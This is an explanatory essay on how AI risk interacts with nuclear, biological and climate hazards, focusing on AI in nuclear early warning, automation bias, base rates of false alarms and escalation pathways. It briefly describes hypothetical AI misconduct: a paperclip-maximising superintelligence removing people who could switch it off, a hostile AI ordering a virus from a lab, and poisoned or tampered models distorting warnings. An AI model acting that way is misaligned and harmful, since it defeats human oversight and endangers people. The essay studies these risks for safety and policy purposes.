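# How AI risk combines with nuclear, biological and climate risks

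## What a joint risk scenario is

A joint scenario is a course of events in which artificial intelligence (AI) and at least one other catastrophic hazard, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change, both affect the outcome. AI can make the other hazard more likely or more severe, and that hazard can also make AI more dangerous. Researchers typically study these hazards separately, as Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues point out in *global systemic risk*, although they all affect the same tightly connected world.

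The Tenerife airport disaster is a well-known example of two dangers combining. On 27 March 1977 a bomb went off in the terminal of Gran Canaria Airport and injured eight people. The authorities closed the airport and sent incoming flights to Los Rodeos, a regional airport on Tenerife, where parked aircraft soon blocked the only long taxiway. Departing planes had to taxi along the runway. In thick fog, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses the case to show how one bad event can create the conditions for a much worse one. The congestion after the bombing removed a safeguard, the separate routes that normally keep taxiing planes clear of those taking off.

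The bomb was only one cause of the collision. Spanish investigators concluded that the primary cause was the KLM captain's decision to take off because he mistakenly believed the tower had cleared the flight. If the taxiway had been open, the runway would probably have been empty when he made the same mistake.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that three layers of defence keep most harmful processes from coming close to wiping people out. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that it then grows to a global scale. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, because people live scattered over the planet, some have several years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild. A hazard has to get through every layer to cause extinction, so the probability that it does is the product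 of the probabilities of passing each one. At Los Rodeos, the separate routes were part of prevention, and the attack at the other airport removed them before anyone made a mistake on the runway.

The response layer is less likely to stop a spreading danger that breaks up cooperation, does not look dangerous at first (such as a disease with a long incubation period), or moves faster than people can react. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect automation to create more large systems with no human in the loop, and so perhaps more ways for damage to spread unchecked.

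Two standard terms fit this scheme. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms human welfare across the world, which happens only when prevention and response have both failed. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, under which a stable worldwide tyranny would also count, because humanity would survive but permanently lose its prospects.

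AI can contribute to a scenario in three ways, which roughly follow the categories of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Malfunction is harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Its extreme form is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Pressure on institutions comes from the spread of AI through work, news and government, which can weaken a society's ability to make decisions even when every system does what its users ask.

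### Five ways in which two risks interact

The runway case shows one kind of interaction. There are at least four others.

- One risk triggers the other: in 2011 a tsunami set off the disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant.
- One makes the other worse: restrictions against COVID-19 hit countries that were already fighting locust swarms, and the two together strained food supplies more than either might have done alone, according to ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a page by a non-profit that studies how to feed people after global disasters.
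- Both share a cause: rivalry between powerful states can bring nuclear war closer and can also hurry the development of AI at the expense of safety.
- One disables the defence against the other: the bomb on Gran Canaria removed the separate taxi routes on Tenerife.
- One prevents recovery from the other: the survivors of a nuclear war fail to rebuild, and a later catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided finishes them.

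Different kinds of joint risk scenario call for different remedies. If one disaster would trigger another, breaking the link between them is enough to prevent the second, even if the first still happens. If the first disaster would disable a defence against the second, the remedy is a backup that the first cannot reach. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of not storing the plan for a power cut on computers. If the danger is a failed recovery, the useful work may be on shelters and food rather than on either hazard directly.

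Unlike in other joint risk scenarios, two risks that share a cause don't act on each other. The shared cause makes the two disasters more likely to happen together than if they were independent. Their happening together may or may not cause extra damage.

Interactions between risks can also reduce harm. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, but they might also accidentally hinder people planning an attack. The researchers' own calculation handles one risk at a time and leaves out such effects, which they list as a limitation.

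### Risk factors and compound risks

A risk factor raises the probability or severity of a catastrophe without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Such a war might leave humanity's long-term prospects intact but could push the combatants to use nuclear or biological weapons, or invent worse ones.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied this idea to AI when much of the writing on AI and extinction assumed machines with at least human-level general intelligence. They argued that even without such machines, AI systems already in use, or close to it, could raise the risk from other sources. Their diagram of the argument links current AI to possible catastrophes, with coloured lines marking seven kinds of causal connection, among them an AI arms race, great power war, malicious use and changes in collective behaviour. One line runs directly from AI to biological risk,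 representing malicious users who might use AI to engineer pathogens. A longer path runs from the algorithms that select what people see on social media, through misinformation, to a public that refuses masks or vaccines in a pandemic.

Tension between states has the most connections in the diagram and bears on five of the six sources of risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen rightly call any ranking based on the diagram "speculative at best". The diagram doesn't quantify the connections, and one strong connection could outweigh four weak ones. They also set aside almost all of AI's benefits, so their work doesn't show AI's net effect.

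A compound risk arises from two or more distinct events that occur together or in sequence. Ozy Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, drew the idea from animal extinctions, which often have several causes at once. Rhinos face both poaching and habitat loss. The black-footed ferret lost habitat, and hunting and plague killed much of its prey, the prairie dog. In Brennan's human example, a nuclear war leaves survivors only in New Zealand. A pandemic and a series of natural disasters then shrink the population until it is too small to sustain itself.

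Two of Brennan's other scenarios involve AI. In one, climate change strains relations between states, which sets off an AI arms race, and somebody deploys a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) whose goals conflict with human survival. The other depends on both AI and lax biosecurity, because a hostile AI only somewhat more capable than people orders a virus from a laboratory that fails to recognise what it is making.

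These are sketches, with no estimate of how likely any of them is. Brennan concedes that the comparison with animals is loose, since neither hunting nor habitat loss seriously threatens humans with extinction. The idea was not entirely new. Readers of the post pointed to earlier work by the risk researcher Seth Baum on double catastrophes, and EA Forum's *Compound existential risk*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces another name for the idea to a 2010 paper. The entry also notes that the events that make up a compound existential risk need not be existential risks themselves, so climate change can belong in a discussion of extinction even for people who, like Brennan, doubt that it could cause extinction alone.

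The same hazard can be either a risk factor or one half of a compound risk. Climate change, for example, is the first when gradual warming worsens relations between states, and the second when it causes a harvest to fail during a pandemic.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Brennan's scenarios depend on events that nobody could overlook. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in a much less conspicuous way.

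A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and usually attributed to a superintelligence. In the standard thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources and removes the people who might switch it off, because both steps serve the goal. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions, none of them existential on its own, caused by many different AI systems across the economy, politics and the military. The disruptions reinforce one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

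Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has weakened trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and attackers can reach critical infrastructure through insecure household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and markets crash. Riots break out among people who no longer believe the news or their governments, states are too busy with their own crises to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

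A superintelligence able to overwhelm everyone could do so without a pandemic or a drought, so other hazards matter mostly beforehand, because they affect how carefully people build it. On the accumulative route, another hazard can deliver the final shock. Kasirzadeh allows that a society weakened by AI becomes more likely to collapse when outside events add to the strain.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes up the distinction, dividing the systemic risks of AI into decisive and accumulative ones and counting mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative. The idea of a slow route dates back to at least 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, cited in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), described a future in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's core values. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that such routes are hard to study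 because the harms grow through repeated use and feedback, with no single event that plainly breaks a rule. Claims about such harms are also hard to refute.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but because civilisation survived it, it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions well enough to predict anything. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is a strength because it directs attention to warning signs and critical thresholds. The objection stands, however, until the models that would find those thresholds are developed and tested against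 historical data, which Kasirzadeh grants still needs to be done.

### A test for interaction

The second objection comes from a broader complaint about vague claims that risks are connected. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape write in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report, that global risks are "accelerating and reinforcing one another" across environmental, technological and security domains. That may well be true, but saying that risks are connected explains nothing unless we specify which risk affects which, how, and which safeguard fails. Without those details, no observation could count against the claim, and nobody could work out what to repair.

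The same complaint partly applies to Kasirzadeh's story, in which AI-assisted bioterrorism is among the background dangers of 2040 but plays no part in the collapse. The diagram by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fares better, largely because it leaves some links out. They expect AI to have no significant effect on the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes, beyond generally weakening society's ability to respond. They also draw no direct link from cybersecurity to any catastrophe, only an indirect one through tension between states. Kasirzadeh's collapse begins with a cyberattack that does its damage directly. She and they therefore disagree about whether cyberattacks can lead directly to catastrophe, and evidence about how power grids fail could help settle the question.

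A failure counts as an interaction between two risks only if it would be absent, or much smaller, with either risk alone. The Tenerife collision meets this test. The bomb injured eight people and the premature take-off alone would probably have injured nobody, but together they led to 583 deaths.

Other candidates fit the definition less well. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the carbon emissions from training AI models among their links to climate risk. These emissions add to warming just as any other industry's do, so they are a harm from AI but involve no interaction between risks. Two disasters with a shared cause count as a joint risk scenario only if the second strikes something the first has already weakened. COVID-19 and the locusts plausibly meet this condition, though ALLFED words the case cautiously and doesn't estimate how each would have affected food supplies by itself.

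That missing estimate points to the main difficulty with the test, which requires knowing what would have happened without one of the factors. Nobody can rerun a global catastrophe to find out, so researchers have to rely on smaller accidents, exercises and models.

Brennan's path from climate change to an AI arms race would pass the test only if the race would be absent, or clearly milder, without climate tensions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a rivalry over AI between the United States and China that grew out of economic and technological competition, and their account of it does not mention climate change. Climate change might still make that race worse, but anyone who claims this has to show how much of the race would remain if the climate were stable.

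## AI in nuclear early warning and decision support

Such interactions are easier to look for in nuclear early warning than in climate politics. Much of the chain from sensor to launch order is publicly known, and parts of it failed long before modern AI, so researchers can ask what AI would change at each step. The chain is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces.

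On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had picked up nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

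People cite the Petrov case both for and against using AI in early warning. Software trained to recognize sunlight reflecting off clouds might have rejected the signal before Petrov saw it. But he doubted the alarm mainly because it did not fit his idea of how a war would start, which was not in the sensor data. The case also reflects selection bias, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and helped to start a war, people would not be citing it as a reassuring example.

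### From sensor to president

Most public information on this subject concerns the United States. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, follows an imagined Russian first strike through the American system. A missile fired from another continent might leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes for every step after the warning, and one fired from a nearby submarine only a few minutes.

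If missiles were launched, infrared satellites would probably detect their hot exhaust first, and ground radars would pick up the missiles later in their flight. By the 1970s, American satellites already compared heat signatures automatically to separate missile plumes from background clutter. Machine learning extends this automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, or recognise the odd readings of a faulty sensor. Fault detection may be the most valuable of these uses, since technical failures caused several past false alarms.

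Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test AI warning systems on missile trials, space launches and simulations. Machine-learning systems are least reliable on events unlike those in their training data. Such events might include an attack with a new type of glide vehicle, or with ordinary missiles launched through heavy jamming during a conventional war. An opponent could also exploit this weakness by presenting the sensors with something the software misreads.

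Next, the system combines the reports. The United States requires dual phenomenology, which means that a warning must rest on several independent sources so that no single fault can produce a convincing alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 specialists, lists merging data from several command centres among the jobs that rule-based AI already does in American early warning.

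In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, was asking companies for software to merge live video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires data to be displayed within 5 seconds of arrival, with a goal of 2 seconds, and the output must serve both human operators and automated command systems. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the request as a missile-defence project, and it isn't specifically about nuclear warning. However, missile defence and nuclear warning share many satellites and radars, so a tool built for one could easily inform the other.

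Errors at this step can be hard to notice. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that poisoned training data or tampered code could distort the combined picture, and that the fault might spread unseen in a large, opaque model. Hays notes that the main warning satellites have passed a strict nuclear certification, but many of the cheaper and more numerous satellites now going into orbit have not, and it is unclear how much weight the software should give their data.

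Officers then judge whether the combined picture shows a real attack. The main danger at this stage is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it. In a Georgia Institute of Technology experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, all 26 volunteers followed a robot guide in what looked like a fire, although half had just seen it navigate badly. Trained officers may do better, as Petrov did. If a language model writes the summary they read, they also have to catch invented details stated with full confidence, a failure termed confabulation in the Federation of American Scientists' memo.

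Hays also cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning about automated speed. The example does not clearly support that warning, because the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while the crew, under stress, reported that it was descending towards them. People can fail by disregarding a machine as well as by trusting it, so telling officers to be sceptical of software would not have saved the airliner.

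If the officers think the warning may be real, a series of conferences begins. Participants assess the data in the first, coordinate a response in the next as the evidence of an attack grows stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. The conferences are scripted and connect the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the main command centres. AI tools could help by modelling how an adversary might react, or by routing messages around damaged links. Hays points out that automatic rerouting could also accidentally cut out key people, which would in effect pass the decision to whoever was still connected.

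Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, choosing from prepared plans or from options that planners adapt to the crisis. AI could adapt these options faster, but it could also recommend a pre-emptive strike before anyone had time to weigh the politics. The procedure that follows an order is deliberately slow, and software built for speed would work against that. Two people must act together, no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone, and electronic locks prevent most weapons from being armed without a valid code.

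Specialists disagree about how dangerous AI is in early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop put early warning among the low-stakes uses, while the memo puts it among the high-stakes ones, with decision support. Hays's ranking suggests that the two have different systems in mind, since it rates software that monitors a sensor's health as low risk and an opaque model whose threat assessment drives a decision to launch as high risk. The workshop's participants were thinking of simple rule-based systems, and they grew more worried when the discussion turned to generative AI.

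### What an alarm is worth

Alarms from even a very accurate early warning system are easy to misread, because attacks are so rare that most alarms may be false. The true rates are unknown, but suppose for illustration that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. Over 10 million days, there would be about 10 attacks, nearly all of which the system would detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

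If AI cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, ten million days would produce about 100 false alarms, or roughly one every 270 years instead of one every 27. That improvement is well worth having, but only about 9% of all alarms would be real, so anyone who treated an alarm as proof of an attack would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. If a screen shows "99%", meaning that the system catches 99% of attacks, a hurried officer may read it as a 99% chance that the alarm is real.

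In a crisis, both the chance of an attack and the false-alarm rate rise. If the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 10,000 per day and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 in 10,000, an alarm would be real about half the time. But false alarms become more likely because forces disperse, conventional missiles fly and intruders probe the networks. In Hays's scenario, satellites register ambiguous heat and radars pick up unusual reflections before anyone has launched anything. If the false-alarm rate also rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the share of real alarms would drop back to 9%. Staff in the warning centre know that an attack has become more likely, but not how much more often the system now errs, so they will probably believe it too readily. Using a model trained on peacetime data makes the error rate harder to judge, because the model's peacetime error rate is a poor guide to its error rate in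 a crisis.

A second sensor helps far more than a better first one, provided that it fails for unrelated reasons. If it has the same error rates as the first, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and an alarm from both is real about 99% of the time. This benefit shrinks sharply if one AI model interprets both sensors. If the model makes the same mistake about the second sensor in just 1 of every 100 false alarms from the first, the chance that a joint alarm is real falls to about 49%. If it repeats half of its mistakes, the chance is about 2%, hardly better than with a single sensor.

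| Illustrative case (each sensor detects 99% of attacks) | Chance of attack per day | False alarms per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| One sensor, calm, tenfold fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| One sensor, crisis raises only the chance of attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |
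| One sensor, crisis raises both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 9% |
| Two independent sensors agree, calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 99% |
| Two sensors agree, shared model repeats 1 mistake in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 49% |
| Two sensors agree, shared model repeats half its mistakes | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 2% |

An incident in November 1979 shows why officers need a separate path to the sensor data. Displays at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computer. Officers convened a threat assessment conference but went no further, since the satellites and radars showed no missiles. The displays agreed only because they shared a computer, and the officers could check the sensor data directly. If all sensor data reached officers only through an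 AI model, they would have no such check. A fault in the model would then be a common cause, a single fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

Such a fault would also meet the test for interaction, because the danger comes from a convincing false alarm during a crisis. In a calm year, a false alarm would most likely end as the one in 1979 did, and a crisis might pass if there were no false alarm.

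### Whether AI would give leaders more time

Supporters of AI in early warning mainly argue that it would save time. Satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can read in a crisis, and Agahi expects AI to process it more efficiently. Hays adds that clearer data would allow longer conferences with more participants. On this view, the 15 to 30 minutes available would stay the same, but less of that time would be spent interpreting sensor data.

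Critics doubt that anyone would use the saved minutes to think. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions and raise the tempo of a conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a larger meeting a year later, where one panellist argued that delay can itself calm a crisis because diplomacy runs through slow human channels. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, puts AI first and treats its adoption as a race.

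The 2026 war against Iran offers some evidence from outside the nuclear field. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the process. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. The deaths alone do not show how much AI contributed. However, speeding up the analysis does not remove errors from the source data, and it leaves less time to find them.

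Both sides could be right about different procedures. Faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide if the rules set the decision as late as possible, but less time if the rules let the decision follow as soon as the analysis is ready. This depends very little on the quality of the AI.

Countries can also gain decision time without AI, but the 2025 workshop found no agreed method for comparing the other options with AI. Hays describes three broad approaches to retaliation: launching on confirmed warning, launching after the first detonations, and waiting until the attack is over. The United States deliberately leaves open which it would follow. A president who was prepared to wait would not have to decide within half an hour, and a false alarm would become clear when no warheads arrived. Waiting requires confidence in the country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after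 absorbing an attack. It would give the president far more time than any improvement in software, so anyone who proposes AI as the way to gain time should have to explain why it is better than a change of doctrine.

### What governments have promised and done

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia is therefore the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that has not accepted the principle. The five do not include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which also have nuclear weapons.

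Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called for such commitments in 2024, writing that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes the Chinese agreement as "a valuable first step" and overall progress as modest. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that the four governments have no shared account of what human control requires in practice. The governments also have no way to verify one another's promises.

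In late 2025, more than 100 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it, so a government can accept the principle of human control and still reject a UN resolution on it.

Older forms of arms control are in worse condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. That year's NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without consensus on an outcome document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the outline of a University of Pennsylvania project, nonetheless suggests that states might agree more readily on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions. The agreement with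 China gives this some support, though neither side had to give up anything it had said it wanted to do.

Hays, drawing on research from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that there are no binding agreements "or even shared norms" on AI in nuclear decision-making. Hays is right that there are no binding agreements, but the four statements are a shared norm, though a limited one.

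The United States will spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade on operating, sustaining and modernising its nuclear forces, but it has been slow to adopt AI in them. NC3 has more than 200 components, many of which the Pentagon is only now converting from analogue to digital. In early 2025 much of NC3 was too old to support AI, and the workshop's participants saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs before anyone installs it. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". But according to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, and in June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis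 and office work. Some nuclear work continued, for example on using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

The promises of human control differ in scope. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Cotton went further in his statement to the Senate, promising a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing the decision.

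The narrower versions of the promise would still hold if AI produced the warning, rated its reliability, summarised it for the president and drew up the options, as long as a person gave the order. In its September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, argues that it becomes unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

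Petrov had ground radars to compare with the computer's warning, his own view of how an attack would look, and a few minutes to think. His case suggests that an officer needs these to overrule a computer, and keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee them. An officer whose satellite and radar data both arrive through one model has no independent source to check against. The 2025 workshop also raised the worry that people's skills decline as they depend on machines, so an officer who has worked for years with reliable software may lose the judgement to question it.

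According to Hays, most analysts would limit AI to supporting people and give it no launch authority. This would rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, which no government is known to be planning. But it would do little about automation bias, which arises when a machine advises and a person decides.

Humans make mistakes too. A misplaced training scenario caused the 1979 alarm, and frightened crew members on the *Vincennes* misread good data. Some of the workshop's participants thought that AI might correct for human bias by presenting a more balanced analysis. It might, particularly if the software were designed to look for reasons to doubt an alarm. Experiments are needed to test whether officers would heed it under pressure, and the participants agreed that there had been too little psychological research on how people respond to different ways of presenting information, with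 or without AI.

### Reviews, tests, firebreaks and audits

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes the task as turning a broad political principle into operational safeguards. Several proposals exist for doing this, but each leaves a different part of the problem unsolved.

A fail-safe review is a regular independent examination of a state's nuclear systems that looks for ways somebody could use a weapon by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that take account of AI. Their great advantage is that they can cover intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, which feed into nuclear decisions but fall outside most promises about human control. But earlier reviews could assume that systems behave much as their designers intended and that engineers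 can test them adequately, and neither assumption is safe with AI. Suppliers may also update the software between reviews, which could make the latest findings out of date.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that Strategic Command, the Pentagon's policy and research offices and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads write a common risk assessment framework for examining each AI tool before use. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up when given data like those it would handle in service, simulate attacks on the software, and watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. Participants in the 2026 meeting likewise wanted to test the whole team of people and AI, because a model can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at another.

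Observing tired operators is the best part of the proposal because it measures automation bias directly. The warning system itself is harder to test. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms happen on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without one. They can replay stored sensor data much faster, but the archive contains no nuclear attack and few days of severe crisis. Simulations can include both, but only in forms that their designers have thought of.

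The firebreaks in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report are rules against gradually expanding the use of AI. Agencies would begin with uses where a failure does limited harm, such as maintenance, logistics and the first sorting of images. They could move a tool closer to decisions only after new review, testing and authorisation. These rules might matter because DIU has requested one product that can serve both analysts and automated workflows.

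These firebreaks are policies that officials would have to enforce, not devices that trip automatically. Officials would feel most pressure to waive them in a crisis, when a tool that had worked well on satellite images looked useful for warning. An automated firebreak could cut a model off when its behaviour became abnormal, but it would need some way to tell a malfunctioning model from one working properly in highly abnormal circumstances, such as a nuclear crisis.

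Audits would let outsiders check why a system reached its conclusions. Hays recommends models whose reasoning people can follow, regular attempts by friendly teams to deceive the models, and a permanent record in which cleared specialists can flag and correct their output. DIU already asks bidders for transparent reasoning, confidence scores and the source of each piece of data. Commercial secrecy and military compartmentalization of information make audits harder. Audits also have to happen before a real warning, because in the few minutes it allows, an officer can only read the explanation on the screen, which comes from the same software as the alarm.

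Hays's first recommendation is to put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, and the base-rate example strongly supports it. In that example, cutting false alarms tenfold raised the chance that an alarm was real to 9%, while adding a second sensor that failed independently raised it to 99%. To keep the sensors independent, the satellites and radars would need separate software, and some officers would have to be able to read the raw data without either program. Separate suppliers would help but might not be enough. If both trained their software on the same archive of missile tests, the programs could share blind spots, so someone would need to test them side by side for common mistakes.

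## AI, deterrence and escalation in a nuclear crisis

Even if warning systems never raised a false alarm, leaders could still start a nuclear war deliberately or drift into one through steps that each look limited. Deterrence restrains them as long as each side expects an attack to bring unbearable retaliation. AI can weaken that restraint without affecting warning systems, for example by leading a state to believe that an enemy has found its hidden missiles.

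Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe six hypothetical pathways by which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could lead to nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions, and they judged swarms of autonomous weapons unlikely to cause one in the near future. Nuclear arsenals can already kill on that scale, so AI could raise the risk of such a catastrophe just by making their use more likely.

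### Six pathways to nuclear use

- Automated decisions: software authorises a launch, or draws up target lists that nobody checks.
- Pressure on human decisions: conflict moves faster, and leaders who misjudge what an opponent's AI can do act in haste.
- Supporting systems: AI fails in a power grid, an intelligence computer or a vehicle that carries warheads, and the trouble spreads to the nuclear forces.
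- The information environment: AI-made disinformation makes it harder for governments and the public to agree on what is happening.
- Cyberattack: AI helps an attacker disrupt nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems use AI themselves.
- Strategic stability: AI elsewhere in the armed forces makes hidden nuclear weapons easier to find, or a race to deploy AI leads states to neglect safety.

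Escalation in a nuclear crisis can lead to a war that a state chooses because it expects to gain by striking first, or to a war that nobody chose. Maas and colleagues, following the researcher James Johnson, distinguish three kinds of unintended escalation. In inadvertent escalation, a leader acts on wrong information. In accidental escalation, human and machine failures combine to cause nuclear use without any properly informed decision. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into war by interfering with their command systems. Deterrence works only against deliberate escalation, and a state that answers every danger with bigger threats and missiles on higher alert may make the other three kinds more likely.

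The agreement between Biden and Xi on human control grew out of five years of unofficial talks, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. It covers only automated decisions, so it does not stop either side from using AI to hunt for submarines, for example.

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative study that draws on interviews with 32 specialists, raises the concern that adversaries could use AI to target the staff of nuclear forces. Phones, apps and networks leave commercial data about almost everyone, and AI can sort it quickly enough to pick out the people who look after nuclear weapons. An adversary could then deceive, harass or extort many of them at once through private channels that employers don't monitor. Shaw and colleagues stress that they report a range of opinions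 and not a consensus, so the study is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how likely such attacks are.

There is better evidence on cyberattack, from war games with human players. In games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer published in 2023, military officers, officials and academics from around the world played through a tense crisis. Many of those who had a cyber tool for breaking into the opponent's nuclear command systems used it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such a tool launched a nuclear attack. The danger in these games came from the tool itself, so AI would add to it by making such tools more common. AI might also help defenders fix vulnerabilities, and Maas and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

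The argument for the information pathway relies mostly on imagined cases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published three by Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University. They involve a conflict over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe.

### Finding hidden weapons

AI's effect on strategic stability deserves the closest look because it could give a rational leader a reason to start a nuclear war. States protect their second-strike capability by hiding part of their forces, usually in submarines or on mobile land vehicles. Cheaper and better naval drones could follow the submarines. Software could search drone video, satellite data and social media posts for the vehicles, as a World Economic Forum article (2018) quoting the policy researcher Edward Geist suggested.

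A state that thinks a rival can find its hidden nuclear forces will fear losing them in a surprise attack. It can respond by dispersing its missiles, keeping them at higher readiness, planning to launch on warning, or letting officers in the field launch them if they lose contact with the capital. All of these make the force harder to destroy, but they also make a mistaken launch more likely, for example after a false alarm.

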